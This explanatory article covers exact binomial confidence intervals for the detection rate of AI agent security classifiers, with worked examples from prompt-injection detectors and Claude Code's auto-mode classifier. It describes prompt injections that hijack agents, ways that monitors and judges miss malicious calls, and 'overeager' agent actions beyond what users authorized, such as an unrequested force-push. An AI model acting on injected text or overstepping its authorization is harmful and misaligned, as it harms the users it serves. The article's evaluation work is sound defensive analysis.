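# Exact binomial confidence intervals for the detection rate of AI agent security classifiers, and what a 100% recall claim can show

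## What does a security classifier's detection rate measure?

A security classifier for AI agents is a model or rule system that labels an agent's inputs or proposed actions as dangerous or safe. Its detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of dangerous inputs or actions that it flags. Developers estimate this rate by running the classifier on a set of test attacks and counting how many it flags, and they often find that it flags all or nearly all of them. How much a perfect result proves depends on what the developers counted and on how well the test attacks represent those the classifier will meet in use.

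An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual loop. The user sets a task, the agent calls a tool such as an email search or a file read, the tool's output enters the agent's context (the text the model works from), and the agent decides on its next step. Strangers write much of that text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing with planted text that gets the agent to recommend it regardless of what the user asked for. In a worse case, an agent answering overnight email reads a message that leads it to share the user's bank statements. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, traces the weakness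 to the model's interface, where the user's request and the retrieved document arrive as one stream of tokens and nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data.

### Screening what the agent reads, gating what it does

A defender can have a classifier score every tool output before the agent receives it. In the deployments Liu considers, the system either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human. The other place for a classifier is between a proposed tool call and its execution. Shaw calls this the chokepoint because a check there can block an action regardless of why the model proposed it.

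For a classifier that checks what the agent reads, a dangerous item is a piece of text that contains an injection, whether or not the agent would have obeyed it. For a classifier that checks the agent's actions, a dangerous item is a harmful tool call, even if no attacker is involved. For example, an agent can delete the wrong branch because it misread a vague request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier in each position. In manual mode, it asks the user before most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, classifiers decide what to approve instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

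An injection probe scans the file contents, web pages, shell output and external tool results that an agent reads. When something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes the text along. The agent therefore still has to decide what to do with text the probe flags.

On the action side, a second model judges each action before it runs, in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err toward blocking. Only if it flags an action does the second stage review the same material, with written reasoning, to weed out false alarms. The second stage can release a flagged action but cannot catch one that the first stage let through, so the pipeline's recall cannot exceed the first stage's. If the first stage flags 98 of 100 dangerous actions and the second upholds 95 of those 98, the pipeline's recall is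 95%. A developer who quoted 98% would be reporting the recall of the first stage alone, which no user runs by itself.

The action classifier works from a reduced transcript, mainly the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the tool outputs so that text planted in them cannot reach it. This also removes some information about where details came from. If the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

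Many actions never reach this classifier. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules settle the actions they match. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, and it sends writes to certain protected paths to the classifier even when a rule allows them.
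2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and file edits in the working directory without review, again with exceptions for protected paths.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. Deletions of critical paths, such as a command to erase the whole disk, get separate handling.

The second step exempts edits inside a project from the classifier because, according to Anthropic, users can review them through version control. If an agent writes something harmful into a source file in the project, the edit does not count as a miss in the classifier's recall, because the classifier never had to judge it. The classifier's recall can therefore differ from the product's. The engineering post describes a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, while the documentation now gives Sonnet 5 as the default, and a detection count from one model does not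 carry over to the other without a new test.

### Recall, miss rate and false-positive rate

All the basic rates come from one table of counts. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 actions past a classifier, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Safe actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is 48 out of 50, or 96%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is 2 out of 50, or 4%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%.

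Recall uses only the top row of the table. A tester who reports "1,000 actions" has only 50 trials for estimating recall, because the other 950 actions are safe. Overall accuracy depends mostly on those safe actions. It is 97.9% in the table, but a classifier that passed every action would still score 95%.

A classifier that flagged everything would have 100% recall, so recall should be reported with the false-positive rate. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the classifier flags an input. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more ordinary work. Liu found that one widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from the agent benchmark AgentDojo at its default threshold. Since a task usually involves several outputs and a single flag can stop it, these false positives would have blocked 69.1%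 of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

### Why attack success rate is a different quantity

Many security tests instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, including any classifier. Shaw checks the tool calls that the agent executed and counts an attack as a success if any call had the effect the attacker wanted, such as sending an email to the attacker's address. This calculation doesn't use a classifier's output, so it also works for systems without one.

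Shaw's results show that the attack success rate can be 0% even when nothing detects the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ran through 43 attack scenarios with no defense. It opened the material containing the injection in 41 of them but never followed the injection. Shaw also excluded a model that could not produce valid tool calls, because an agent that cannot act has a low attack success rate however secure it is.

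This confusion is harder to spot when a classifier is in place. Shaw ran a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, through the same 43 attacks, and one succeeded without any defense. He then added a judge, a second model that reviewed each proposed call against the user's request. Again one attack succeeded, for a success rate of 2.3%. The agent had proposed only one malicious call in the whole run, and the judge let it through. The judge therefore caught zero of one, and the 2.3% success rate doesn't show that it stops almost 98% of attacks. An action classifier is tested only when the agent attempts something dangerous, so the better the agent resists injections, the less we can learn about the classifier from such a test. Shaw's harness records blocked calls to distinguish attacks that the defense stopped from those that the agent never attempted. The problem grows with stronger models. In tests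 that Anthropic commissioned, injections against its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, even without auto mode's safeguards.

The two rates are connected by simple arithmetic:

attack success rate = (miss rate × success rate of missed attacks) + (recall × success rate of flagged attacks)

The second term is zero if a flag always blocks the attack, but it may be nonzero if a flag only adds a warning, as with auto mode's probe.

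*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors on 210 injections hidden in documents, then gave the same documents to two small open models to see which injections took effect. ProtectAI v2 missed 143 of the 210 (68%), and 38% of those it missed worked on the larger model. So 26% of all the injections both passed the detector and worked. The detection rate can't be inferred from that figure alone, because the other 74% combines the 32% that the detector caught with the 42% that it missed but the model didn't follow.

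Biswas found no evidence that the detector was better at catching the injections that would have succeeded. He compared the success rates of missed and caught injections on the unprotected models, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for every pairing of detector and model. Both target models were small and had no defensive instructions. A more resistant model would lower the 26%, but the detector's miss rate would stay at 68%.

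### Measured recall and true recall

Measured recall is the number of caught attacks divided by the number of test attacks. Even when every catch and miss is counted correctly, it describes only the attacks in the test. A buyer wants to know true recall, which nobody observes directly. True recall is the share of an attack population that the classifier would catch. The attack population is the set of attacks, with their frequencies, from which the test attacks are treated as a random sample.

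NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks generally. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Its uncertainty ranges are wider for generalized accuracy because they must also account for chance in which questions were included in the set.

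That luck can be large. Take a classifier with a true recall of 95%, which misses one attack in twenty over the long run, and test it on 20 attacks drawn independently at random from the population. The chance that it catches the first is 0.95, the chance that it catches the first two is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that it catches all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A classifier with a true recall of 95% would therefore catch all 20 attacks in 36% of such tests. The chance of a perfect score is 82% if the true recall is 99%, 12% if it is 90%, and only about 1% if it is 80%. A developer whose classifier catches all 20 attacks can therefore rule out a true recall of 80% with some confidence, but has little reason to rule out 90% and no good reason to rule out 95%.

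A confidence interval is the range of true values that the result does not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if one sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The level therefore describes the method over many uses, and the tester cannot tell whether any single interval contains the true value.

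An interval can bound the true value from both sides or from one. For a security classifier, the concern is that true recall is lower than the test suggests, so the useful figure is the lower bound, the smallest true recall that the result does not rule out. From here on, lower bounds on recall and upper bounds on miss rates and attack success rates are one-sided at 95% confidence unless stated otherwise. For 20 catches out of 20, the lower bound is between 80% and 90%. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method calculates its value from binomial probabilities like those above.

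The strength of a 100% recall claim depends first on how many attacks the developers ran, because 20 out of 20 and 2,000 out of 2,000 are both 100%. How the developers sampled the attacks matters just as much. The multiplication above assumes independent random draws. Twenty rewordings of one injection don't meet that assumption, and neither do twenty attacks that the developers had already used to tune the classifier. The claim also depends on what the attacks represent. A sample from a public collection supports a statement about that collection, but the operator of an agent has to deal with whatever attackers send next. Several well-known detectors had near-perfect rates in their own evaluations but performed poorly when *MUZZLE* (2026) tested them on new injections produced by an automated attacker.

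## How is the exact interval computed, and why use it?

To compute the exact interval, a tester discards every possible value of true recall that would make the observed result too unlikely. The remaining values form the interval. Clopper and Pearson (1934) introduced the method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* for any proportion estimated from a random sample. They wrote that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability. Statisticians call their interval exact because it is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, while most alternatives approximate those probabilities with a normal curve.

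### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose a tester draws n attacks independently from the attack population, and the classifier catches each with probability p, its true recall. The number caught, X, then has a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways the classifier can catch k of the n attacks. The factor p^k is the chance that it catches those k, and (1 − p)^(n−k) is the chance that it misses the others. For example, with 20 attacks and a true recall of 90%, the chance of exactly 19 catches is 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or 27%.

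For a perfect score the formula shrinks to pⁿ, which for 20 attacks is 12% at a true recall of 90% but only about 1% at 80%. The lower bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to a level α that the tester fixed in advance. For 95% confidence α is 0.05, so the tester solves p²⁰ = 0.05 and gets 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. For any number of attacks, all caught:

lower bound = α^(1/n)

If the true recall were below 86.1%, fewer than one test in twenty would end with 20 of 20.

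When the classifier misses some attacks, the chance of the exact count is no longer a good guide, because in a large test every single count is unlikely. A classifier with a true recall of 95% catches exactly 950 of 1,000 attacks only about 6% of the time, although no result would fit it better. The tester therefore uses the chance of doing at least as well as observed, and the lower bound is the value of p that solves

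P(X ≥ k) = α.

For 19 catches out of 20, the left side is the chance of 20 catches plus the chance of 19, or p²⁰ + 20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p). This comes to 6.9% when p is 80% and 4.6% when p is 78%. A computer searches between these values of p and finds the solution, 78.4%. One miss in 20 lowers the bound by almost eight percentage points.

Software usually skips the search and reads the bound from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. To see why this works, imagine simulating the test by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each attack and counting the attack as caught if its number is at most p. The simulation has at least k catches exactly when the k-th smallest number is at most p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers has a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The chance of at least k catches is therefore the chance that a draw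 from this distribution is at most p, and the value of p that makes it equal to α is the distribution's α quantile:

lower bound = α quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

The lower bound is `beta.ppf(0.05, k, n - k + 1)` in Python's SciPy library and `BETA.INV(0.05, k, n-k+1)` in a spreadsheet. With no misses, the k-th smallest number is the largest of the n. The chance that it is at most p is pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives α^(1/n) again. With no catches, the lower bound is zero.

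### One-sided bounds and two-sided intervals

The upper limit comes from the other tail of the distribution. A true recall is implausibly high if it would rarely produce a result as poor as the one observed, so the tester solves for the p at which the chance of k or fewer catches is small. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% equally between the tails:

lower limit = 0.025 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

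upper limit = 0.975 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For 19 of 20, the interval runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. After a perfect score, the upper limit is 100% because a true recall of 100% is consistent with the result.

At 95% confidence, the lower limit of a two-sided interval is below the one-sided bound, because it allows 2.5% for error on that side instead of 5%. If a classifier catches 52 of 52 attacks, the one-sided bound is 0.05^(1/52), or 94.4%, and the two-sided interval starts at 0.025^(1/52), or 93.2%. Both are correct, so a reported figure has to be labeled as one or the other. The one-sided bound suits a claim that recall is at least some value, while the two-sided interval also shows how high recall could be.

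Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode included 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Employees had denied these actions or Anthropic had flagged them afterward. The full two-stage classifier missed 17% of them, which means nine misses, since no other whole count out of 52 rounds to 17%. The exact two-sided interval for the miss rate runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. The estimated recall is therefore 83%, with an interval from 69.7% to 91.8% and a one-sided lower bound of 71.7%.

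The count of nine is an inference, because Anthropic published only percentages. Its 6.6% figure for the first stage on the same actions doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may therefore have averaged over several runs or weighted the actions, which would make the interval above approximate.

The interval still affects how one reads Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic describes the 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts, and arguably as a step back for those who review every action carefully. The first judgment holds anywhere in the interval, since those users had no check. The second depends on how often a careful reviewer would miss such an action. A reviewer who misses 15% could be better or worse than a classifier whose miss rate is between 8% and 30%. A larger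 sample would narrow the interval. The same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, for which the exact interval is only about 4% to 7%. That interval lies entirely below the one for the real actions, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates.

A larger set would not by itself fix the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history with a force-push.

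### What the 95% guarantees

The exact method guarantees that the lower bound will be too high in at most 5% of repeated tests, whatever the true recall and however small the test. This is because the chance of k or more catches rises with recall, so the bound for a count of k exceeds the true recall only if, at the true recall, the chance of k or more catches is below 5%. If c is the smallest such count, the bound is too high only when the classifier makes c or more catches, which happens in less than 5% of tests. The same reasoning applied to the upper bound, with 2.5% allowed on each side, gives a two-sided interval that contains the true recall in at least 95% of tests.

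Coverage usually exceeds 95% because the number of catches must be a whole number. Consider a classifier with a true recall of 80% and a test of 20 attacks. The chance of 19 or more catches is 6.9% and the chance of 20 is 1.2%, so no count has a tail chance of exactly 5%. Because 6.9% is above 5%, the lower bound for 19 catches is below 80%, which is correct. Only a perfect score gives a lower bound above the true recall, so coverage is 98.8%.

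The 95% coverage guarantee applies to a series of tests, not to any single one, as André, Heitz and colleagues stress in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). A result of 52 of 52 therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that the classifier's true recall is above 94.4%. That probability would also depend on how common good classifiers are.

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 classifiers, each on its own random sample of 52 attacks. Of the classifiers, 9,900 have a true recall of 90% and 100 have a true recall of 99.9%. A classifier with 90% recall has a 0.42% chance of a perfect score, so about 41 of them get one, as do about 95 of those with 99.9% recall. Of the 136 perfect scores, 30% belong to classifiers whose true recall is 90%, well below the bound of 94.4%. The guarantee still holds, because the bound is too high in fewer than 3% of the 10,000 tests.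 But those errors are concentrated among the highest scores, which developers are most likely to publish.

### What other methods give after a perfect score

The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

measured recall ± 1.96 × √(measured recall × (1 − measured recall) / n)

When measured recall is 100%, the term under the square root in the normal-approximation formula is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% whether the test used 10 attacks or 10,000. Some textbooks allow the formula only when there are at least five or ten each of successes and failures, and a perfect score has no failures.

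The bootstrap fails for a different reason. It draws thousands of samples from the recorded results, with replacement, each the same size as the original, and uses the spread of their detection rates as the uncertainty. If every recorded result is a catch, every sample has a detection rate of 100%, so the spread is zero.

One monitor tested in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) reads a language model's internal activations to determine whether the model has seen an injection. On 99 cases with an injection and 40 clean cases, its AUROC was 1.000, with a bootstrap interval of [1.000, 1.000] from 1,000 redrawn samples. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with an injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean case. Every case with an injection outscored every clean one, so the same was true in every redrawn sample. The exact interval doesn't apply directly to AUROC,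 because the 3,960 comparisons between pairs reuse the same 139 cases. For scale, a perfect count of 40 out of 40 has an exact lower bound of only 92.8%. André and colleagues warn that such single-point intervals are misleading because they leave out the uncertainty about cases outside the sample.

Three other methods give usable limits. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate value of true recall instead of from the measured recall. After a perfect score, its lower limit is n/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The Agresti-Coull interval adds about two catches and two misses to the data and applies the Wald formula. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and uses a prior distribution with extra weight near 0% and 100%.

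The table below gives the results for 100 catches out of 100. The last column shows the chance of a perfect score if true recall were equal to the one-sided bound. That chance must be no more than 5% for the bound to have 95% confidence.

| Method | Lower limit, two-sided 95% | Lower bound, one-sided 95% | Chance of 100 of 100 at the one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% | 100% | 100% |
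| Bootstrap | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agresti-Coull | 95.6% | 96.8% | 4% |
| Wilson | 96.3% | 97.4% | 7% |
| Exact | 96.4% | 97.0% | 5% |
| Jeffreys | 97.5% | 98.1% | 15% |

The exact interval is known for being wide, and for middling results it is wider than the Wilson interval. For 3 successes in 10 trials, Park and Leemis give an exact interval of 6.7% to 65.2% and a Wilson interval of 10.8% to 60.3%. After 100 successes in 100 trials, however, the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly wider than the exact one, although the one-sided Wilson lower bound is still higher, at 97.4% against 97.0%. After a perfect result, switching from exact to Wilson therefore strengthens a developer's claim only if the report uses a one-sided bound.

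### The dispute over conservatism

Many statisticians advise against the exact interval. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, argued that its coverage tends to be too high and Wald's too low, while Wilson's stays close to the stated level even in very small samples. In a white paper by Minitab, a statistics software company, nominal 95% intervals for samples of 50 contained the true proportion 96.9% of the time with the exact method and 90.1% with Wald's, averaged over all possible true proportions.

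Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the exact interval "wastefully conservative". They object that an interval that contains the true rate 98% of the time when the user asked for 95% is longer than it needs to be. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and find the simpler Agresti-Coull interval about as good for larger samples.

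They mainly criticized the Wald interval, and nobody in the published discussion disagreed with that criticism. Part of their evidence concerns rare events, such as a good classifier's misses. For a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, from 592 trials on, the interval computed after a single event ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate. A user who doesn't know the true rate cannot tell when adding one trial will cause such a drop.

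The exact interval had defenders in the same discussion. George Casella objected to any interval whose coverage falls below its stated confidence, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a less serious fault than too little. They also pointed to other exact intervals that keep the guarantee and are shorter than Clopper and Pearson's. Brown and colleagues replied that 95% should mean "approximately 95%", as it does in most modern statistics, where the models are only approximately true. They said the shorter exact intervals were still up to 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, a difference they did not consider negligible.

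They granted that the binomial model is a special case because it sometimes holds with very high precision. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) makes the same observation and reports that some regulators require exact intervals because the coverage of these intervals cannot fall below the stated level. The binomial model may be less accurate for a security test, because test attacks are rarely a true random sample of what attackers will send. Although the arithmetic is exact, no choice of interval corrects for that sampling problem.

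Most of this dispute concerns two-sided intervals and coverage averaged over a wide range of true proportions. A claim about a security classifier is usually one-sided and concerns recall near 100%, where the methods behave differently. Suppose true recall is 99% and the test has 100 attacks. Two-sided coverage is about 63% for Wald, 92% for Wilson and 98% for the exact interval. Wald fails mainly because 37% of such tests end in a perfect score, which gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's errors are less harmful because they make the classifier look worse than it is. They occur when the classifier happens to miss three or more attacks and the whole interval falls below 99%. The lowest coverage that Brown and colleagues report for Wilson, 83.8%, also comes from this kind of error when the rate is recall. With 100 attacks, it occurs at a true recall of about 99.8%, where a single miss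 puts the whole interval below the true value.

A one-sided Wilson lower bound can be too high more often than its confidence level allows. After 100 of 100, the 95% bound is 97.4%, but a classifier with a true recall just under that would score 100 of 100 in about 7% of tests, slightly more than the intended 5%. For the Jeffreys bound, the corresponding rate is about 15%. Brown and colleagues explain that the Wilson interval's errors on its two sides largely cancel, so the interval as a whole can be accurate when its separate limits are not. They take no firm position on whether this matters, but suggest that it might when people use the limits one at a time.

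They also found that the Jeffreys interval covers poorly when the true rate is very near 0% or 100%, and they proposed a modified version. For a perfect score, which is what a 100% recall claim reports, the modified lower limit is (α/2)^(1/n). This is the same as the exact limit, even though their paper is a leading critique of the exact interval.

After a perfect score, no method that guarantees 95% coverage can give a higher one-sided lower bound than the exact method. Suppose a method gave a bound of 98% after a classifier detected 100 of 100 attacks. A classifier with a true recall of 97.5% gets a perfect score in 8% of such tests, and each time the bound would be too high, so the method's coverage would be at most 92%. The same argument rules out every bound above α^(1/n), which is 97.0% here. To get a higher bound after a perfect score, a developer must give up the coverage guarantee,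 accept a lower confidence level, use outside information or test more attacks. The criticism that exact intervals are wider than necessary therefore does not apply to this case, although it is fair for two-sided intervals and for results with many misses.

Recent work on agents makes the same distinction. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an AI agent worse, uses Wilson intervals for everyday results and Clopper-Pearson intervals where it needs a formal guarantee. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds a safety shield, which blocks an agent's action unless the action is safe enough under every plausible error rate of the agent's sensors. The paper computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each error rate, then adds up the intervals' stated failure rates to limit the chance that any of them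 is wrong. This limit is valid only if no interval fails more often than stated, so the proof would not hold for intervals that are right only on average.

A security claim is more like the shield than the everyday test result, because buyers will treat the lower bound as a floor and may use it to estimate how many attacks get through. A floor that is too high harms them more than one that is slightly too low, so the exact bound is the better choice. If a report gives a one-sided Wilson bound instead, the difference at 100 attacks is under half a percentage point and is no reason to reject the result. A Wald or bootstrap interval of zero width is a reason to reject it, because the interval would be the same however many attacks the developer ran.

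### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that true recall is above some value, which the exact method cannot. The analyst states a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of true recall is before the test, and then updates it with the results. Lyles, Weiss and Waller (2019), in *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions*, name the uniform and Jeffreys priors as the starting points for such intervals.

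The uniform prior treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k catches in n attacks, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). If the classifier caught everything, this is Beta(n + 1, 1), under which the probability that true recall is below p is p^(n + 1). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

Bayesian lower bound = 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

With a uniform prior, the lower bound equals the exact bound computed with one more caught attack. For 52 of 52, this raises it from 94.4% to 94.5%. An analyst who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that true recall is above 94.5%.

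The prior matters most when the test is small:

| Attacks, all caught | Exact bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 60.7% | 69.4% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 99.70% | 99.81% |

Both priors are supposed to express little prior knowledge, yet their bounds differ by almost nine percentage points after five attacks. A confident developer could choose a much stronger prior. A Beta(19, 1) prior, which has an average recall of 95%, has the same effect as adding 19 catches to the test results. Five catches out of five would then give a bound of 0.05^(1/24), or 88.3%, nearly all of it from the prior. After 1,000 catches out of 1,000, the same prior gives 99.71%, about the same as the exact method, which uses no prior.

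A prior can also include evidence, such as the results of earlier tests of similar classifiers on similar attacks. In the imagined laboratory with 10,000 classifiers, the right prior would be the proportions of weak and strong classifiers, and using it would lead to a much more cautious conclusion than using a uniform prior. Developers seldom know such proportions, and they have an incentive to assume favorable ones. If a report includes a Bayesian bound, readers need to see the prior and the exact bound next to it so they can judge how much of the claim comes from the test.

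## How many attacks must a test set contain?

The exact lower bound after a perfect score, 0.05^(1/n), also determines how large a test must be. A team chooses the recall r it wants to support and finds the smallest number of attacks, n, for which rⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(r), rounded up.

For a recall of 99%, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the test needs 299 attacks. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the sizes for 99% confidence. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the same formula to plan audits of filters that pick documents for human review.

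| Recall to support | Attacks, all caught, 95% confidence | Attacks, all caught, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A test set needs ten times as many attacks to demonstrate 99.9% recall instead of 99%, but only about 50% more to raise the confidence level from 95% to 99%.

### The rule of three

For high recall there is a shortcut that needs no logarithms. If m is the miss rate, 1 − r, then ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The formula becomes n ≈ 3/m. Solved for m, it gives the bound after n attacks with no misses:

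upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3/n.

A score of 300 out of 300 therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 1%. This "rule of three" is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper for doctors on events that have not yet happened, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in medicine to 1975.

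*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the 1983 examples. An established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old rate. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse. Similarly, if a team replaces a classifier that misses 0.15% of attacks with one that has caught 167 out of 167, the new classifier could still miss as many as 1.8%.

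Both approximations overstate the miss rate, so the rule never makes a classifier look better than the exact bound does. It gives 30% for 10 attacks (the exact bound is 25.9%), 10% for 30 attacks (9.5%) and 3% for 100 attacks (2.95%). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30 cases. For smaller samples, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in a published comment on the article by Winkler and colleagues. For 20 attacks this gives 13.8%, slightly below the exact 13.9%, so a published bound should still come from the exact formula.

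People go wrong when they use the rule's upper limit as a best guess. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own estimate of the false-positive rate, which also drew on expert opinion, was about a third as high and raised the chance to 5.3%, so using the upper limit had understated her risk. An operator would make the same mistake by treating the upper limit on a classifier's false-positive rate as the actual rate when deciding whether to investigate an alarm.

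### What a miss costs

A team that demands a perfect score fails on a single miss. It can allow for misses by running a longer test. If it allows c misses, n has to be large enough that a classifier with a true recall of exactly r would miss c or fewer attacks at most 5% of the time:

P(misses ≤ c) ≤ 0.05.

To support 99% recall, the team needs 299 attacks with no misses, 473 with one miss, 628 with two, or 773 with three. On 473 attacks, a classifier with 99% recall has a 0.86% chance of missing none and a 4.12% chance of missing exactly one, a total of just under 5%. The rule of three gives a quick estimate when there are no misses, and replacing its 3 with 4.7 or 6.3 gives an estimate for one or two misses.

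The team has to choose its plan before it sees any results. Suppose it runs 299 attacks and stops if the classifier catches them all. If not, it extends the test to 473 attacks and accepts one miss, and if that fails too, it extends the test to 628 and accepts two. Any one of these tests alone would pass a classifier with 99% recall no more than 5% of the time. The sequence passes it 9.3% of the time, because the classifier gets three chances. A reader who saw only a final count of 626 out of 628 could not tell that the team had extended the test.

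A team can legitimately extend a test if it plans the extension in advance and divides the allowed error between the checks, a method called error spending. For example, it could allow 2.5% for error at each of two checks. It would pass the classifier if it caught 368 out of 368 attacks, and otherwise continue to 555 attacks and pass it if it missed only one. The total risk of error stays within 5%, but each stage needs more attacks than the corresponding single test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also mention confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the tester stops. They require testers to set the rule for either method before examining the results.

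A team that sets only the number of attacks in advance can report whatever bound results. If it commits to 473 attacks, the exact bound is valid however many the classifier misses, because the results did not influence the length of the test. If the team repairs the classifier after a miss, it needs fresh attacks to test the repaired version.

### Why a team has to claim less than it believes

The sizes above ensure that a classifier below the claimed recall rarely passes, but a good classifier can still fail. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 99% passes the 299-attack test only 5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99.9% passes 74% of the time (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74).

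| Test to support 99% recall | Chance of passing if true recall is 99% | If 99.5% | If 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 attacks, no misses | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 attacks, at most one miss | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 attacks, at most two misses | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A classifier with 99.5% recall fails the shortest test 78% of the time, so a failed test is weak evidence that recall is below 99%.

Animal welfare inspectors face the same planning problem when they check that, say, fewer than 5% of animals suffer a particular harm. In *How many to sample?*, Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth (2019) assume that the rate fails the standard unless the data show otherwise. They use an exact one-sided test and advise planning for at least an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below the standard when it is. A classifier needs a true recall of 99.93% to have an 80% chance of passing the 299-attack test,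 which means its miss rate must be about one-thirteenth of the 1% the team wants to rule out.

The closer the claimed recall is to the recall a team expects, the more attacks the test needs. A team that believes its classifier has 99.5% recall and wants to support a claim of 99% needs about 1,950 attacks, with up to 12 misses allowed, and passes about 81% of the time. A team that believes its classifier has 99% recall and wants to support only 95% needs 124 attacks, with two misses allowed, and passes 87% of the time. For a team with a few hundred attacks, the more modest claim is usually the better plan.

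### Bounds for separate categories

Suppose the test has 300 attacks in ten categories of 30 each, and the classifier catches them all. The lower bound for the whole set is 99.0%. For any one category it is 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5%, because only 30 of the attacks belong to that category. The overall bound also applies to a population in which the ten categories are equally common. If an operator's attackers all use the same category, the lower bound for that operator is only 90.5%.

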